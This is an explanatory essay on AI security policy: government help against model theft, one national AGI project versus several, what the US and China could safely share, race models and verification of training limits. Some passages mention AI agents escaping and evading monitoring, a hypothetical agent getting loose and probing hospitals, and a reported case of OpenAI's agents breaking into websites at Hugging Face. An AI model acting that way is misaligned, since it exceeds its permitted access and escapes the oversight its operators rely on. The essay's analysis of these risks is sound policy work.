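Companies can also get help from the government without revealing anything to one another. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, is mainly about how the armed forces and intelligence agencies use AI. It also gave several officials, including the director of the National Security Agency, 120 days to develop partnerships with willing companies to protect the most advanced American AI from theft and distillation.

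Partnerships with the government may include intelligence about threats, joint exercises in which friendly experts attack an AI system, help with vetting, and better protection for data centres. The government can also support security research that companies can't do alone, and give them technical help similar to what defence contractors receive. Companies can't get some of this help, such as checks against intelligence files, from each other.

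The government could also pass on warnings between companies. If a spy approached researchers at three companies, each company might dismiss its own case as an odd conversation, while an agency that heard about all three could recognise a pattern. The companies would not have to share customer data or methods with one another. But an agency that collected secrets from all of them would become a valuable target, so it makes sense for companies to tell it about attacks and not about how they train models.

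Companies may hesitate to accept the government's help with security because the government is also a powerful customer. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* describes that help as one incentive the government uses to influence AI companies, and the loss of contracts as the penalty. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop contract terms that barred the use of its model for lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. A company in a dispute like that might not want to give officials access to its security systems.

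Under the memorandum, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, as far as the law allows. They can make exceptions of up to a year, including for sharing threat intelligence, so a dispute over military use need not stop warnings about spies. The memorandum tells agencies to buy models from several companies and criticises past dependence on single suppliers. The administration's policy is therefore to help separate companies improve their security rather than to merge them.

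### One national project

Some writers have proposed or predicted a single government-led project to develop AGI. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) discusses one possible legal route, the Defense Production Act, which lets the president control the distribution of materials and services essential to national defence. The government might use it to claim so much computing power that nobody else could train the most advanced models. Experts disagree about whether this is feasible, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

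*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, is the most careful comparison of one project with several. It describes itself as a rough research note and its conclusions as uncertain. It finds good security arguments both for a single project and for several.

A single project would have fewer security systems that could fail, and perhaps fewer models to guard. It could spend more on security than any one company, and close ties with the government would give it access to the best protection the state can offer, including security clearances.

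Separate companies also have a weakest-link problem. Suppose three companies know much the same things, and each has a 20% chance of a serious break-in each year. The chance of a break-in at one or more of them is 49%, so a single project would be safer if its own risk was below that. If the three had entirely different secrets, a break-in at one would expose only a third of the total. The expected share lost would then be 20%, and the single project would need a risk below 20% to be safer.

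But a single project would attract stronger attacks. It would be one of the few targets that the most capable states reserve their class 5 operations for, and even RAND's security level 5 might not stop such an operation. Forethought adds that the attacks might begin earlier, before the project had finished building its defences.

Merging companies reduces the number of security systems, but the number of people and buildings to protect depends on the project's size. If a national project employed many more people than the companies it replaced, spies could have more ways in. A fair comparison would hold the total number of staff constant. The single project should then have fewer weak points, since it would need only one set of software and rules.

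To extend the merger example to a project of this kind, suppose three companies with 1,000 informed staff each combine, with no barriers between them and no secrets in common beforehand. On the earlier assumptions, research becomes 3^0.4 = 1.55 times as fast, while the yearly risk of a leak rises from 63% to 95%. Combining is worthwhile if a leak would destroy less than about 66% of the lead. If government vetting halved each person's risk, this limit would rise to 96%. If greater efforts by spies doubled each person's risk, it would fall to 60%. On these numbers, better vetting would help a national project more than extra attention from spies would hurt it, because a leak from 3,000 people is already almost certain at the original rate.

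That calculation makes two assumptions that favor the single project. The first is that research would speed up as planned, but Forethought points out that a large government project could be bureaucratic and that fewer competing teams might produce fewer new ideas. The second is that China would not react. China might combine its own companies too, in which case the American lead could stay the same or even shrink.

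The comparison between pooled and separate research also depends on when it is made. A project with all the companies' computing power would reach any given level of AI ability sooner than the companies would separately, which would give spies less time to get in before that point but also give security staff less time to prepare.

Forethought thinks it would be harder to steal weights from one project than from several, but that attackers would try harder, and it can't tell which effect is larger. The answer may depend on the attacker. Criminal groups and weaker states would probably give up if the defences became strong enough, whereas China has the means and motive to keep trying. One project would therefore be better at stopping dangerous models from spreading widely than at keeping them from China.

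The case for a single project is much weaker if the government can protect several companies equally well. It could set strict security rules and help companies meet them, as NSPM-11 begins to do on a voluntary basis. Forethought's researchers see no reason in principle why this couldn't work, though they say they are not security experts. They tentatively conclude that a single project would probably be harmful overall, mainly because it would give too much power to the few people who controlled it.

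Forethought suggests a middle option between full competition and a single project. A central project would only train base models and test their safety, and it would have to share models close to its best with private companies, which would adapt them and sell access. The expensive training runs and the most valuable insights would be in one heavily guarded place, and the companies could still compete for customers. But the central staff would know how to build the best models in the country, so a spy among them could give away more than a spy at any single company today.

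## Sharing research with a rival state

If two American AI companies pool their research, China learns about it only through a leak, whereas a Chinese partner would receive it directly. Sharing with that partner therefore makes sense only where it reduces a danger to both countries by more than it strengthens China.

American and Chinese researchers already work together a good deal. In 2017 China overtook Britain as the main source of foreign co-authors on American AI safety papers, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025). Most American AI safety papers still have no foreign co-author. The two governments have cooperated much less. They held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November they agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

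### Deciding what is safe to share

Bucknall and colleagues consider four risks of joint safety research. It could make the most capable AI systems more capable, help the rival catch up, or expose secrets about things other than AI, such as the weak points of a power grid. It could also give the rival a chance to do harm, for instance by putting a backdoor (a hidden means of access) into shared software. Even real safety work can carry the first risk. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), for example, made models better behaved but also much more useful.

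They then apply these criteria to four areas of research.

| Area | Joint work | Main worry | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Ways to prove claims about a model or data centre | Inspectors see other secrets; a hidden flaw lets a partner fake compliance | Easier |
| Protocols | Shared definitions and good practice | A country bends the standard in its own favour | Easier |
| Infrastructure | Shared software or computing facilities | The rival uses them to build better models, or plants a backdoor | Harder |
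| Evaluations | Tests of what models can do | The rival learns how to get more out of its own models | Harder |

These ratings are based on judgement. All 22 authors worked at Western institutions, and Chinese officials might worry about different things. The paper also leaves out the benefits of each area, so a harder one could still be worth pursuing.

A shared definition of an AI incident is an example of a protocol. To write it, American and Chinese officials would have to agree which events to report, how serious they must be and whom to tell. The Chinese side would learn what American officials worry about, but much of that is already public. It would not see any models, code or training methods. A definition that is too detailed would be dangerous, however. A list of the signals that reveal an escaping AI agent, for example, would show how a company's monitoring works, so the officials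 would have to leave it out.

A joint evaluation of whether models can attack a power grid would reveal far more. To write realistic tasks, the Americans would have to use what they know about how grids fail. Testers also use special techniques to draw out a model's full abilities. Bucknall and colleagues cite telling a model to "think step by step", which greatly improved results on many tasks and which some developers later built into their products. A partner who learned a similar technique in a joint test could use it to improve its own models. A state that wanted a model for attacking grids could also use the finished test as a target.

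The two countries could test models for false or biased content with much less risk. They could also share the software that runs tests while each writes its own questions. The British government's AI Security Institute already publishes such software, called Inspect.

### Nuclear-weapon locks

In the early 1960s the United States shared a safety technology with an enemy when it gave the Soviet Union the basic designs for permissive action links, coded locks that prevent anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Bucknall and colleagues, who draw on work by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, say this was possible because both countries would benefit from fewer accidents and because the early locks were simple. An American could explain a coded switch in an arming circuit without revealing how the bomb worked. Soviet engineers could then build locks for their own weapons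 without having to trust American parts.

China asked the United States for help with locks for nuclear weapons in the early 1990s, but the Clinton administration refused because it thought the answer would reveal too much about American weapons. By then American engineers were building the locks deep into the warhead. After 2001 the United States helped Pakistan guard its arsenal without handing over the locks. David Sanger and William Broad reported in The New York Times in 2007 that Pakistanis also suspected American technology might contain a hidden off switch.

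A company can explain some AI safety measures to a rival without revealing anything about its models. For example, it can recommend keeping an agent's monitoring system where the agent can't alter it, or requiring a second person's approval before an agent gets internet access. A method of training a model to behave well is harder to share safely, because an engineer would struggle to explain it without explaining how the company trains models in general.

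### Knowing how far ahead a rival is

Joint tests and incident reports reveal each side's capabilities to the other, even if neither shares its methods. Two game-theoretic models lead to different conclusions about whether this makes a race safer.

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman model a race between several teams to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and μ, and then chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. Otherwise the winner gets 1 and the losers get 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the teams don't care who wins, and at e = 1 they think a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

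Suppose two states have full information and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader's safety level, meaning its chance of avoiding disaster, is s, the follower can win only by choosing a level below s − Δ. Winning is then worth almost s − Δ to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s, where e is the enmity between them. The follower therefore takes that risk if es is greater than Δ. If Δ is at least e, the leader can keep full safety. Otherwise, it deters the follower by lowering its own safety to Δ/e. With total enmity (e = 1), a leader that is 0.6 ahead accepts a 40% risk of disaster, and one that is only 0.2 ahead accepts 80%.

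If neither state knows any capability, even its own, both choose a safety level of μ/(2e), up to a maximum of 1. If each state knows only its own capability, c, it chooses a safety level of c/(1 + e). The table shows the average risk of disaster under these formulas. A higher μ means that capability matters more relative to risk-taking.

| | Neither state knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Each knows both |
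|---|---|---|---|
| Total enmity (e = 1), μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Total enmity (e = 1), μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Half enmity (e = 0.5), μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman conclude that the danger grows as teams learn more about one another and about themselves. Even in their model, that conclusion depends on how hostile the two states are. Ignorance is safest in every row, but learning about the rival increases the danger in the second row and reduces it in the third.

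The safest column also requires teams not to know how capable their own models are, but every real AI company can test its models. The middle column requires each state to hide its progress from the other's spies. The last column doesn't require progress to be secret. All three require methods to stay secret, because the model fixes each team's capability at the start and stealing methods would change it.

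*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024), by Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager, compares the same three states of knowledge but drops the assumption that the best performer always wins. A lead in performance only makes victory more likely, and a race is more decisive if a small lead greatly improves the chance of winning. They find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous.

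In a simplified model, two equally capable states compete with total enmity, meaning that each considers the other's victory as bad as a disaster. Each percentage point of safety a state gives up adds d percentage points to its chance of winning. Each state then does best with a safety level, or chance of avoiding disaster, of 1/(2d). The risk of disaster is therefore 50% if d is 1 and 75% if d is 2.

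Emery-Xu, Park and Trager also find that revealing capabilities has two opposing effects. A state can be careful if it learns that its rival's capabilities are far from its own, but it has reason to cut corners if they are close. Whether openness helps depends on which effect is stronger in a given race. Their argument for openness only works if each state believes what the other discloses, and a state has an obvious reason to bluff.

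The United States leads China in AI by only a few months, which complicates the case for openness. But China can already estimate that lead from released models, so the United States gains little by hiding what those models can do. It is harder to decide how much to reveal about unreleased models.

### Checking an agreement without exposing methods

If the two countries agreed to limit the size of training runs, each would want proof that the other was complying, but neither would let foreign inspectors read its code.

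Bucknall and colleagues distinguish between checking a particular claim and finding out whatever one can. An inspector who asks whether a company used a given dataset should learn only yes or no, while one who asks what data the company used learns its methods. The Open Skies Treaty applied a similar idea to military surveillance. Its members could fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution, so each country knew in advance how much the others could see.

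Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a way for inspectors to check that a developer's AI training runs are permitted. During training, each chip would occasionally record a digital fingerprint of the model's weights, which identifies the weights but can't be used to reconstruct them. The developer would keep a full record of the training run on its own premises. Inspectors would later read the fingerprints from a random sample of chips and ask the developer to show that each one came from a permitted run. The developer would then repeat short stretches of the training in a facility that both sides trusted, and the inspectors would check whether the fingerprints matched.

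The inspectors would not need to examine many chips. If a state used 5% of its chips for a forbidden run, a random sample of 60 chips would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95^60) of including at least one that was used. This works only if nobody can tamper with the fingerprints and the inspectors know about every chip, including any that were smuggled.

The technical safeguards for sharing research are not ready for use between rival states. Bucknall and colleagues describe methods for checking computing power as nascent. Confidential computing could help, but it is weakest against someone with physical access to the machine, and a state always has physical access to its own machines. Zero-knowledge proofs, which prove a statement without revealing anything else, would expose even less, but they take far more computation than the work they check, which is a serious obstacle for a large training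 run. Formal verification, which proves mathematically that a system meets a specification, is still inadequate for language models.

Today, satellite photographs can show that a large data centre exists, but not what its chips are doing. Inspectors could find out more, but they might also learn what hardware a company has installed and how it guards the building.

Developing the tools together is also risky, because one country could hide a flaw that would later let it fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing them in public and paying large rewards to anyone who finds such a flaw. The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 is an encouraging precedent. American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites, which helped their governments make progress on arms control while they were still rivals.

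### The US–China dialogue

The American and Chinese governments are working on something much more modest. In September 2026 they held their first talks on AI within their regular trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a continuing dialogue on AI. The White House calls it the Super Intelligence Dialogue, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The next exchange was due by November.

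The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by 玉渊谭天, a commentary outlet linked to China's state broadcaster, proposes that the two countries agree on what counts as a major risk, and then on which incidents to report, how quickly, and what happens to a country that fails to report them. These topics are close to the protocols that Bucknall and colleagues rate as easier to share.

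Xi called for closer communication on AI safety when he met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported. The next day, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. That goes further than the 2024 nuclear agreement. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* pointed out that no written statement from the meeting included it.

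The summit doesn't seem to have been the promised exchange. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next dialogue as set for that month, and UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the governments had fixed it for the 27th. Both articles preview the meeting, so they don't establish that it took place or what it covered.

In mid-November the governments had also not said publicly who would staff the incident channel, what they would have to report or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. He thought one likely reason for an alert would be an AI agent breaking into websites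 in either country, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

A useful alert could be short. If an American company's AI agent got loose and began probing Chinese hospitals, the Chinese authorities would need to know that it was an accident, which systems were at risk and how to recognise the agent, but not how the company had trained it. They would still learn from the alert that an American company had an agent capable of such an attack, perhaps in a model it had not released. A company afraid of revealing its progress would therefore have a reason to report late. Triolo thinks the channel's survival depends on how well it protects sensitive information.

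### Why each side distrusts the other

American officials say they are being asked to cooperate with a country that steals from them. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal American AI, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). Three US agencies alleged mass distillation, which China denies, in the same month that Trump and Xi agreed on the dialogue. Bessent, who heads the American side, says the US lead in AI is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers are already using.

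China objects most to American control over chips. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, exporters now need a licence to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, unless the company is headquartered in the United States. China's commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied and threatened countermeasures. The rule took effect on the day the leaders met.

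Chip export controls and the theft of AI research reinforce each other. A country that can't buy enough chips has a stronger reason to steal methods that make better use of them, and evidence of theft strengthens the case in Washington for tighter controls. The controls could also make Chinese officials suspicious of American safety proposals. A limit on training runs, for example, would preserve the lead of whichever country was ahead when the limit began.

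The size of the American lead has mixed effects on the talks. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American research institute, thinks Trump's confidence in the lead makes him more willing to approve the talks. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said at a Council on Foreign Relations panel that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder, VOA reported. He thought September's limited results might be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow.

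### Slowing down while ahead

Aschenbrenner argues that a lead gives time for safety checks, but this depends on keeping secrets while development is paused. A company six months ahead could stop for three months and still be three months ahead, provided its rival learned nothing from it during the pause. If the rival stole its methods at the start of the pause and had enough computing power to use them, the company would lose its lead at once and fall another month behind with each month it stayed paused.

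Staff can still leak what they know during a pause. At the hypothetical leak rate used earlier, 0.1% per person per year, a company with 1,000 informed staff has a 22% chance of at least one leak in three months. With 200 informed staff, the chance is 5%. Theft of the model's weights would be worse, because the rival would have the model that the company had paused to make safe, possibly without the safeguards.

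In the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, a leader that is 0.4 ahead under total enmity accepts a 60% risk of disaster. If a leak halves its lead, it accepts 80%. A real company may behave this way even if nothing has leaked. If it can't rule out a theft, it has to plan for a smaller lead than it seems to have, and it will be reluctant to stop.

An agreement that both countries should slow down has the same weakness. Checks on computing power are designed to detect training runs, and copying a file of weights doesn't involve one. A state could keep its promise not to train a larger model and still acquire its rival's, so each side would have reason to doubt that the other had slowed down.

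Bucknall and colleagues include standards for protecting model weights among the protocols that rivals might write together, as long as no company has to reveal its own defences. The United States and China would both benefit if criminals and smaller states found it harder to steal powerful models. But better protection would also keep out American and Chinese spies, and a government that expects to gain more from stealing than it loses to theft has little reason to help its rival improve its security.
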